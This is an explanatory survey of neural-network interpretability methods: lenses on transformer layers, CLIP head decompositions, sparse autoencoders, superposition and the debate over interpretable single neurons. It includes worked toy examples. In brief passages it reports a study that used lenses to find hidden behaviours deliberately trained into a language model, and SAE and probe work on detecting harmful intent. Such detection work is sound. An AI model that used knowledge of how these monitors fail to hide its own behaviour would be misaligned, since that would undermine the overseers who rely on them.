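In a transformer, researchers can ask a more direct question without training anything. The residual stream is a sum, so the score for each answer is a sum of contributions from the components that wrote to it. Suppose a tiny network has a residual stream of only two numbers. The first roughly stands for stripes and the second for a horse-like body. The output weights are (2, 1) for "zebra" and (−1, 2) for "horse". Each contribution is the dot product of what a component adds with these weights:

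| Component | Adds to the stream | Zebra logit | Horse logit | Zebra minus horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Head A | (2, 0) | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Head B | (0, 3) | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| MLP block | (1, −1) | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| Total | (3, 3) | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The network answers "zebra", mostly because of head A. Head B raises the zebra logit by 3 but the horse logit by 6, so overall it pushes the network towards the wrong answer. The zebra column alone doesn't show this, so it helps to compare two answers. As with any such split, the figures cover only direct contributions.

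### The logit lens

The same sum can be stopped early. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the residual stream after some intermediate layer and applies the output weights to it as if the network had no more layers. For a language model with residual stream h after layer ℓ, the readout is

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

where W holds one row of output weights for each word or word fragment (token) in the vocabulary, and norm is the model's final rescaling step. Reading every layer in this way shows how the model's best guess develops.

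The logit lens assumes that all layers store a concept in the same direction. Training doesn't require this, since only the last layers have to match the output weights. Suppose an early layer of the tiny network stores stripes in the second number, and later layers move them to the first. An early vector (0, 3) then means "very stripy", but the logit lens gives zebra a score of 3 and horse a score of 6, so it ranks horse first.

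In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) corrected for such changes by training a separate linear map, plus a constant, for each layer. They found this tuned lens more reliable than the logit lens on language models with up to 20 billion parameters. However, because they trained the maps to reproduce the model's final output, the maps can learn to guess the answer from an early clue. If a model reaches an answer through an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip that step and show the answer.

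### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a lens based on cause and effect within the network. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that gives, for a slight change in each number of an early activation, the resulting change in each number of the final one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, computed it for activations throughout a thousand samples of text and took the average:

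J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here t is the position of the early activation and t′ is the same position or a later one. Averaging removes the particular use that one passage makes of an activation and keeps its general tendency to make the model say certain words, now or later. The readout is then

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

In the tiny network, J would swap the two numbers and turn (0, 3) into (3, 0). The logits would become 6 for zebra and −3 for horse, which is the correct order. If J changes nothing, the formula reduces to the logit lens, and in the last few layers of real models the two methods agree closely. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why an average of derivatives works. The average approximates the best linear readout, with errors that depend on how non-linear the network is and how far its activations depart from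 a normal distribution.

The lens can reveal steps that never appear in a model's output. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. At one point in the copied sentence, the readout moved from "arithmetic" in early layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. They also asked the model to think of a sport. When they swapped the lens's direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby instead. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

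The lens is bound to show some link with the output, because it measures effects on output words. A more informative test split the model's full representation of a concept into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder at the same strength. The lens therefore finds a small part of the activation that strongly affects what the model reports, but does not read most of the activation.

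The lens is also limited to naming concepts that fit in one token, although natural language autoencoders can describe activations at greater length. Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they show little besides the next word. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that the lens finds a model's variables but not how the model computes them. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed attempt to replicate the results on GPT-2, though that model, from 2019, is much older and smaller than the Claude models.

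### What changed in October 2026

The Jacobian lens is computed from an average that weights every position in the text equally, although some positions contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released a revision called the J++ lens. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weighting mostly removes clusters that give poor readouts. The result is still a single matrix per layer, so it is no harder to use than the original.

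The revision also filters out spurious words and adopts a change from *R-lens*, an earlier post on the AI Alignment Forum. Computing a Jacobian means working backwards from the last layer, and errors build up toward the early ones. The R-lens reduces these errors by treating some quantities, such as the divisor in each rescaling step, as constants in this calculation. The R-lens produced "Japan" at layer 2 when applied to the word "sushi" in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, whereas the original lens first did so at layer 14. Deleting the R-lens's directions for such intermediate concepts usually harmed the models' answers more than deleting the original lens's directions. In the smallest models, the R-lens's readouts were no better than the original lens's.

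Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but describe the results as preliminary. In an independent test, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used several lenses to look for hidden behaviours that they had trained into a language model. The J++ lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings when applied to changes in the weights, but not consistently when applied to changes in the activations. They also note that the J++ lens depends on labelled examples, since its weights come from questions with a known intermediate step. This partly revives the worry about probes that learn the task, although with eight clusters the lens learns only eight weights per layer, far fewer than an ordinary probe.

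### Lenses on images

A lens needs output words, so researchers can apply it to images most directly in models that answer questions about pictures. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter to connect a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. They then asked which part of the combined system recognises objects. For photographs of a dog on grass, the logit lens gave "grass" almost everywhere in the image in the early layers, and "dog" began to outrank it on the dog's own patches only in the middle of the language model. This suggested that the language model recognised the dog, but the Jacobian lens already gave "dog" on those patches by layer 12.

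A linear probe supported the second reading. It separated objects from background at the adapter's output, before any processing by the language model, with a score of 0.96 out of 1. The model's 78 layers together added at most 0.03. The language model's bias toward certain words had apparently skewed the logit lens's results. In a separate test, the lens labelled cats as dogs until about layer 45.

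However, the Jacobian lens failed on smaller models. When Lee and colleagues added its "cat" direction to GLM-5.2's activations for pictures of dogs, the "cat" logit overtook "dog" in at least 22 of 24 tests. But in three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the lens recovered little information and the same intervention changed at most one answer in 12, even though they named the animals correctly. A poor readout therefore does not show that a model lacks the concept.

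Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the Jacobian lens into the vision encoder, where it can identify objects and colours patch by patch. They had to subtract the average activation over ordinary photographs, because otherwise the same uninformative words ranked highest for every image. As their model learned to connect pictures with language, object names became readable early, but its ability to bring forward only what the question asked about developed later.

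### Reading CLIP by head, patch and description

CLIP has no vocabulary of output words, but it places images and captions in one shared space. A piece of its image representation can therefore be compared directly with a phrase. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to label individual attention heads. They concentrated on the last four attention layers, which supply most of the direct contributions. They divided the attention part of the representation into terms

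c(i, l, h) = P · α · V · zᵢ

for patch i, layer l and head h. Here zᵢ is the vector for the patch as it enters the layer, α is how much attention the head pays to it from the class token, V is the head's fixed weight matrix, and P projects the result into the shared space. Adding the terms over patches gives the total contribution of a head. Adding them over layers and heads gives the contribution of a patch.

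To describe a head in words, they wrote an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts from the head's contributions to many images and a pool of 3,498 descriptions, which the researchers had generated with ChatGPT:

1. Compute the dot product of every description with the head's contribution to every image.
2. Choose the description whose scores vary most between images.
3. Remove that description's direction from the head's contributions and from the remaining descriptions.
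4. Repeat until there are enough descriptions, usually 60.

Step 3 prevents the algorithm from repeatedly choosing near-synonyms. To check the result, the researchers kept only the part of each head's contribution that its 60 descriptions could express, and replaced everything else in the representation with averages. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell only from 75.25 to 72.77 per cent. The descriptions therefore cover most of what the heads contribute to classification, although this does not prove that each description correctly names its direction.

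Some heads specialised. The top descriptions for one head were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Others specialised in colours, textures, letters, the number of objects or the place where a photograph was taken. Comparing images by the output of one specialised head finds pictures that match in a single respect, such as colour. But many heads had no clear role. The researchers suggest that these may have no coherent function, may work only in combination, or may respond to something missing from the pool of descriptions.

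The contributions of patches show where in the image the evidence came from. When one head's strongest description was "Photo taken in Paris, France", the patches responsible showed the Eiffel Tower. Adding up these contributions across all heads for a class name gives a map that separates the object from its background. On 4,276 images, this method labelled 75.2 per cent of pixels correctly, against 70.3 per cent for the best earlier method in the comparison.

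The researchers then used the head labels to remove a misleading cue. In the Waterbirds dataset, water birds and land birds are pasted onto water or land backgrounds, and models often classify the background instead of the bird. The researchers picked out the heads that dealt with location and replaced their direct contributions with averages, without retraining. In the middle-sized of three CLIP models, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent.

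Part of that gain was not specific to location. Removing ten random heads raised the figure to 57.7 per cent in the best of five attempts, and choosing the heads by their labels raised it about 15 points higher. The smallest model improved from 45.6 to 57.5 per cent and the largest from 37.2 to 43.3. The researchers also had to know in advance that location was the problem and assign the head roles by hand.

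*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extends the approach to vision transformers that did not learn from captions, by mapping their components' contributions into CLIP's space. Some of these models restrict attention to windows or blocks of the image, so they need a more general procedure than the simple sum over heads and patches.

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) studies a version of CLIP built on a convolutional network, which has attention only in its final pooling layer. That layer has few heads compared with the number of concepts CLIP has learned, so each head mixes several of them. The study therefore splits the representation further, into one term for each neuron-head pair. Each term still lies in the shared image-text space, so researchers can compare it with text as they did with whole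 heads.

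## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on recorded activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It needs neither the labelled examples that probes require nor the list of words that most lenses require. Researchers work out what the features respond to only after training, so they may find some that nobody had thought to look for. The method depends on a hypothesis about how networks store features.

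### More features than neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of directions almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n. When features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to help represent several features, which would explain polysemantic neurons such as InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron. Some researchers reject this explanation and argue that people can understand single neurons directly.

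The smallest useful example has three features and two neurons. Suppose the network stores stripes, wheels and feathers along directions 120 degrees apart:

stripes = (1, 0), wheels = (−0.5, 0.87), feathers = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature. Each active feature adds 1 to its own reading and −0.5 to each of the other two, because the directions are 120° apart and cos 120° = −0.5.

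| Active features | Activation vector | Readings for stripes, wheels, feathers | After a threshold at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Stripes and wheels | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Stripes, with wheels at strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the threshold removes both false readings and leaves the correct one. If two features are equally active, each halves the other's reading. A feature less than half as strong as another reads as zero, and three equally active features give the same readings as no active features.

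The storage therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each of the three features appears independently in 1 per cent of images, only about 1 per cent of the images that contain at least one of them contain two or more. If each appears in half of all images, 57 per cent do. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the general condition that there must be far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features in total.

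Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature gives its neighbours a false reading of +0.31, which the ReLU does not remove because it is positive. Subtracting a large enough constant before the ReLU would remove the false reading but also lower the true one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this shrinkage as the usual drawback of suppressing interference.

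These were toy networks with artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what to generalise from them to real networks. Some features in real networks also seem to have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer does store features in superposition, the task is to recover the directions without knowing them in advance. An SAE does this with an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation ĥ:

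z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

Here b and c are vectors of constants. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the corresponding entry of z is the feature's strength for this input. The encoder does much the same as the readings in the table, taking a dot product for each feature and then applying a threshold. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

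The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features, with weight λ. This penalty also slightly lowers the feature strengths. For a single feature of true strength 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs on CLIP and on DINOv2, which learned without captions. Their procedure was as follows:

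1. Run ImageNet's 1.2 million training images through the unchanged model and save the activation of every patch at layer 11 of 12.
2. Subtract the average activation and rescale each vector to length 1.
3. Create an SAE with 24,576 features, 32 times the 768 dimensions of the activations.
4. Feed it a batch of 16,384 activations and adjust its weights to reduce the loss.
5. Rescale every decoder column to length 1. Otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns.
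6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until it has processed 100 million activations.

The procedure uses no labels, but it involves human judgement. Stevens and colleagues chose λ and the learning rate by looking at the resulting features.

Most variants change how the SAE enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty and does not shrink the entries it keeps. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, which lets some images use more features than others.

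Matryoshka SAEs address a problem with large dictionaries, where a general feature such as "bird" can split into many narrow ones. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, using only the first few features, then larger groups, up to the full dictionary. The early features must work without the later ones, which pushes them to be general. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on photographs of living things, with five groups sized to match the levels of biological classification from kingdom to family. Later groups tended to hold more specific features, but the trend was weak and uneven.

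A transcoder has the same sparse middle layer as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. Its features therefore describe what the block computes rather than what a layer contains, which makes transcoders useful for tracing circuits. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released transcoders for CLIP in *Prisma*, along with more than 80 trained SAEs for vision models. They measured how much CLIP's error rose when they replaced an MLP block with a transcoder, and how much it rose when they deleted the block's output instead. Across eleven blocks, the rise was 84 to 98 per cent smaller with the transcoder.

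### What changes for images

Researchers can train an SAE on a vision transformer's class-token vectors or on its patch vectors. An SAE trained on the class token tends to find features of whole images, while one trained on patches can also show where in the image a feature is active. Joseph and colleagues trained both kinds on CLIP and measured the share of features that were ever active. For the class token, the share rose from about 4 per cent in the first layer to nearly 100 per cent in the last. For patches, it fell irregularly from 100 to 56 per cent. Joseph and colleagues suggest that information moves from the patches to the class token as the network builds its summary of the image.

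Their more surprising result concerned density. Good SAEs for the language model GPT-2 use between 12 and 74 active features per token. Those for CLIP used about 500 or more per patch to reach a similar quality of reconstruction. Joseph and colleagues offer four possible explanations:

- Images may carry more information per token than text does.
- This version of CLIP divides an image into about 50 patches, whereas GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens, so each patch may have to carry more.
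- The class token and the patches have different statistics and may need different levels of sparsity.
- Researchers developed the training methods for language, and methods designed for images might find sparser features.

The figure of 500 also depends on the sparsity penalty. Many of the patch SAEs in the collection had an extremely weak penalty and explained 99 per cent of the variance in the activations with roughly 1,000 active features. The SAE for one late layer had a much stronger penalty and explained 72 per cent with only 89. For the class token, TopK SAEs limited to 64 active features explained between 84 and 96 per cent. CLIP's activations can therefore be approximated fairly well with fewer than 500 features. However, Joseph and colleagues found polysemantic features in their TopK SAEs and suspect that the limit should have been higher.

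They also found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction sometimes improved the model. In CLIP's last layer, a TopK SAE lowered the error from 6.762 to 6.758. Deleting the activation instead raised the error to 6.909, so the improvement was only about 3 per cent as large as that increase. The SAE may be removing noise, but nobody has confirmed this.

### What vision SAEs have found

Stevens and colleagues used their two SAEs to compare CLIP with DINOv2. In CLIP they found a feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to car crashes and plane crashes, in cartoons as well as photographs. DINOv2's nearest match to the Brazil feature responded most strongly to lamps. They conclude that training with captions gave CLIP cultural and abstract concepts that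 DINOv2 lacks. This is plausible, but failing to find a feature with one SAE is weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

They also tested whether their feature labels predicted the effect of changing a feature. When they reduced a "blue feathers" feature in a classifier built on CLIP, its prediction for an image of a blue jay changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. When they suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2, the predictions for the sandy areas of a photograph changed to "earth" and "water", and the rest hardly changed. Suppressing a "car" feature also removed a van from the output. These are chosen examples, with no count of how often such edits failed.

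Pach and colleagues proposed a monosemanticity score to measure how focused a feature is. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, as measured by a separate vision model, DINOv2, with more weight on pairs in which both images strongly activate the feature. To check the score, they showed online workers the 16 top images for each of two units and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority answer agreed with the score on 79 per cent of 1,000 such questions. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two units' scores were close and above 90 per cent when they were far apart.

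The best ordinary neuron in each CLIP layer they studied scored 0.01. The best SAE feature scored at least 0.57 even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. The average SAE feature scored much lower, between 0.12 and 0.23 in the last layer depending on the type and size of the SAE, compared with 0.01 for the average neuron. When similarity was measured with CLIP instead of DINOv2, the averages were 0.48 for neurons and between 0.54 and 0.62 for SAE features.

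Part of the gap probably comes from how the score works. Ordinary neurons are active to some degree on almost every image, so their score may be little more than the similarity of two random images. That would explain why nearly all of them have the same score. The user study supports using the score to rank units, but the 0.01 does not measure how mixed a neuron's top images are.

Allowing fewer active features per image made the features more focused, but the SAE explained less of the variance. With one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37 and the SAE explained 31 per cent of the variance. With 50, the average score fell to 0.07 and the SAE explained 75 per cent. Pach and colleagues used 20 for most of their work. They also used single SAE features to steer what a chatbot reported about an image.

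Another test is whether an SAE finds concepts that people have already labelled. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on DINOv3's activations for ImageNet and checked its features against ADE20K, a dataset with human-drawn outlines of objects and surfaces such as people, roads and toilets. For each labelled class, they picked the single feature that best predicted it. They did the same with three older methods: k-means, which sorts activations into clusters; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation; and SemiNMF, which builds activations from parts that can only be added.

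| Method | Average precision | Classes with a reasonably good match (%) | Purity of the 16 top patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 2.6 | 0.795 |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9 | 0.612 |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 7.9 | 0.696 |
| SAE | 0.224 | 26.4 | 0.748 |

The SAE clearly did best at matching whole classes, although about three quarters of the classes still had no good match. K-means had the purest top patches but matched almost no classes, so looking only at top-ranked images would again be misleadingly favourable. The comparison was not perfectly even, since the SAE had 16,384 features and PCA had far fewer directions. But k-means also had 16,384 clusters and did worst, so the number of candidates cannot fully explain the SAE's advantage.

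An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its features mix several concepts. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on a convolutional network that identifies aircraft, and the SAE explained 99.8 per cent of the variance. One feature responded mainly to rear landing gear but also to engines, and only on the Boeing 737. Another responded to landing-gear struts, parts of the fuselage and areas near the engines. A researcher might easily have labelled both features "landing gear" and overlooked the other parts.

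### Do the measures of interpretability agree?

Studies of vision SAEs often report reconstruction error and sparsity, which are easy to compute, and assume that a good dictionary by these measures will make sense to people. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this assumption in September 2026. They adapted the autointerpretability score, which researchers had developed for language models. The idea is that a good explanation of a feature should let someone predict when the feature will be active. Their version has five steps:

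1. Train an SAE on patch activations.
2. Divide each image into a four-by-four grid and have a captioning model describe the textures, shapes and colours in every square.
3. Give a language model the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a feature, and ask it what the feature responds to.
4. Give a language model this explanation with captions from ten new images, five strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activation in every square.
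5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A score of 1 means perfect prediction. When the researchers shuffled the captions as a control, the average score in one setting fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the language model was using what the captions described.

They also compared the procedure with people. Participants did the same explaining and predicting for two features, one for branches and one for water, working from the images themselves. Sixteen of the 21 gave usable answers. For the 14 test images on which the features were active, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' at 0.62. With so few images, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model predicted both features better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. These results are encouraging,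 but they cover only two easily named features, and the score may not work for obscure ones.

Chiaburu and colleagues then scored 27 combinations of three SAE types, three vision models and three image collections. The third SAE type, matching pursuit, picks features one at a time, choosing each to explain what the earlier ones did not. The table gives the range of results for each type.

| SAE type | Share of features active at once | Variance explained | Monosemanticity score | Autointerpretability score |
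|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 93–99% | 0.003–0.106 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.002–0.058 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.0004–0.015 | 0.28–0.43 |

All three types reconstructed the activations well, but their autointerpretability scores differed greatly. The TopK SAEs were the hardest to explain, and reconstruction alone gave no reason to avoid them.

The researchers also computed three measures of the dictionary. Coherence is the similarity of its two most similar directions, the out-of-distribution score measures how far the directions lie from any real activation, and connectivity is the share of feature pairs that are ever active together. Only three pairs of measures correlated strongly, and two of those correlations had the wrong sign. In SAE theory, features should be both sparse and nearly at right angles, but here the sparser dictionaries contained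 more similar directions. The autointerpretability and monosemanticity scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure.

The two scores even gave opposite results on whether an SAE helps. In the last layer of DINOv2, SAE features had a higher autointerpretability score than the model's own neurons (0.35 versus 0.28) but a lower monosemanticity score (0.050 versus 0.060).

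Some of this disagreement may come from how the researchers set up the measures. Their formula for monosemanticity divides by the number of image pairs, without correcting for how rarely a feature is active. A feature that responded fully to 1 per cent of images and to nothing else could score at most about 0.0001, even if those images were identical. Pach and colleagues print the same formula but report scores of 1.00, which the formula could not produce on a varied set of images, so they probably made the correction. Connectivity was at its maximum in 23 of the 27 combinations, so it varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. Coherence depends on a single pair of directions out of about 75 million.

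The ReLU and TopK SAEs were also far from sparse. About 6,100 of their 12,288 features were active, although the activations had only 384 or 768 dimensions. Superposition works only when few features are active at once. Only matching pursuit, with about 100 active features, met this condition, and it had the highest average autointerpretability score. The captions also lose information, so a feature for "accidents" might score badly because the captioning model described only colours and textures. The study therefore gives good reason not to trust any single measure, but it does not show that well-trained vision SAEs are uninterpretable.

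### Instability, random baselines and practical tasks

Stronger doubts about SAEs come mostly from work on language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. On the language model Llama 3 8B, two such SAEs shared only about 30 per cent of their features. If SAEs uncovered the features a network really uses, two runs should find mostly the same ones. This variation also weakens comparisons such as the one between CLIP and DINOv2, because another run might have found a Brazil feature in DINOv2.

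Defenders of SAEs can accept this result and still treat a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations, as Paulo and Belrose suggest, without claiming that it is complete or unique. Fel and colleagues (2025) tried to make training more stable. Their Archetypal SAE for vision models builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations and gives more consistent dictionaries. But agreement between runs would not prove that the features are the right ones, since a training method can produce the same error every time.

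In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the directions SAEs learn matter. They built SAEs in which some normally trained parts, such as the feature directions, were left at random values. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on tests of interpretability, probing and editing. On artificial data with known features, trained SAEs reconstructed the data fairly well but recovered only a small fraction of the features.

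One possible reply is that the tests are too easy. A large random dictionary will contain some direction close to almost any simple concept, and the rest of the SAE can still learn when to use it. Beattie and colleagues' SAE matched labelled classes far better than three other methods did, which is some evidence that learning a sparse dictionary helps in vision. However, none of the three was an SAE with random directions, so the comparison does not directly address the objection. Future studies of vision SAEs should include that baseline, which requires little more than training another SAE.

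In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using SAEs to detect harmful intent in messages to a language model. A linear probe on the raw activations did this almost perfectly, even for kinds of message that were missing from the training data. Probes that used a few SAE features did worse on these unfamiliar messages. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be as useful as it had hoped and gave them lower priority in its research.

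Peng and colleagues (2025) responded to such results in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Researchers can name and label harmful intent in advance, so they can train a probe to detect it. An SAE should be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. The distinction is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up one of the original hopes for SAEs, that their features would also be the best means of monitoring and controlling models.

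Beattie and colleagues tested the use that Peng and colleagues recommend on *Heliconius* butterflies, some of which closely mimic one another. They ranked SAE features by how well each separated two subspecies, using only the subspecies' names as labels. The top features consistently matched markings that experts already use to tell the butterflies apart. Beattie and colleagues leave the harder test of finding a marking that experts did not know about to future work.

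## Whether single neurons can be understood directly

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they concluded that a network's individual neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be studied directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, argued that it was wrong. The dispute that followed involves three questions: whether people can label a neuron, whether the label covers everything the neuron does, and whether the labels add up to an account of the network. Recent evidence is encouraging on the first question and mixed on the second, and there is little evidence on the third.

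### The cat-and-car neuron and the car-and-dog circuit

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* also described a circuit that seemed to show how such mixtures arise. One layer had a neuron for cars, but in the next layer the car feature appeared to spread across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, thought later neurons could recover the car feature from this combination. They presented the circuit as an example of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues later demonstrated in toy networks.

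If real networks worked this way, the features that share a neuron would be mostly unrelated. A network could pack its features in many almost equally good ways, so researchers would have to separate them before studying anything else.

However, a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out. Suppose a network has two neurons and stores only two features, at right angles to each other:

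stripes = (0.71, 0.71), wheels = (0.71, −0.71)

A neuron can respond to both stripes and wheels even when the network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately and the features do not interfere. A neuron that responds to unrelated features like this is called polysemantic. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, is one possible explanation for polysemanticity, but it does not explain this example.

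### Cammarata's explanation

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and Olah misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, he thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He says that in the car-and-dog circuit, no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car. He also says he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

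A single circuit was weak evidence for a general claim about networks. But a second one may be lacking partly because much of the field moved on to studying toy networks and learned features.

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it comes to detect related concepts, then concepts related to those. For example, one neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 design and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They too had expanded to neighbouring concepts.

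The things that share a neuron should be arbitrary under superposition, but under recursive generalization each addition should resemble something the neuron already detected. Watching neurons during training is therefore a sensible test, although people can find a connection between almost any two things after the fact. Cat faces and car fronts are also both symmetrical, with a pair of round, shiny shapes, so a V shape is not the only feature that could connect them. Researchers could test the V explanation with pictures of V shapes that contain neither cats nor cars. They could also mix the concepts a neuron actually added with concepts from other neurons and ask judges to tell them apart.

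### A retrained InceptionV1

Cammarata's main evidence from vision is a new version of InceptionV1. When he and his colleagues first studied the network, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He now blames architectural problems that overloaded the later layers, made worse by weak tools for studying them. He retrained the network with newer improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the new version's last layer are easily interpretable.

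He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they run out of neurons, the small versions should contain the most arbitrary mixtures. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while the larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This may be better evidence against superposition than the 99 per cent figure, because superposition should be easiest to see in small networks.

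"Easily interpretable" is a matter of judgement, though, and Cammarata presents the essay as informal research and a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier.

Zimmermann and colleagues, in their stricter test, also found that people could predict units in newer image models no more easily than those in the original InceptionV1. Both results can be right, because they compared different models and did not focus on the last layer. Running their test on the retrained network would show whether other people can predict its neurons as well as its creator can label them.

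*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared neurons with principal components. In AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, the most important components explained the network more completely than the most important neurons did, and participants in a user study found the components easier to interpret. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1 and may have similar faults.

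### How many neurons have one main job

In many current language models, a neuron needs two labels. It computes two dot products with its input x, g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. It is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. Since u can have either sign, so can the activation. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction to a positive one. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles. When g is large and positive,

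a ≈ gu = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

The positive pole therefore responds most to inputs along w_up + w_gate, and the negative pole to inputs along w_up − w_gate. For this reason, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats the two poles as separate features.

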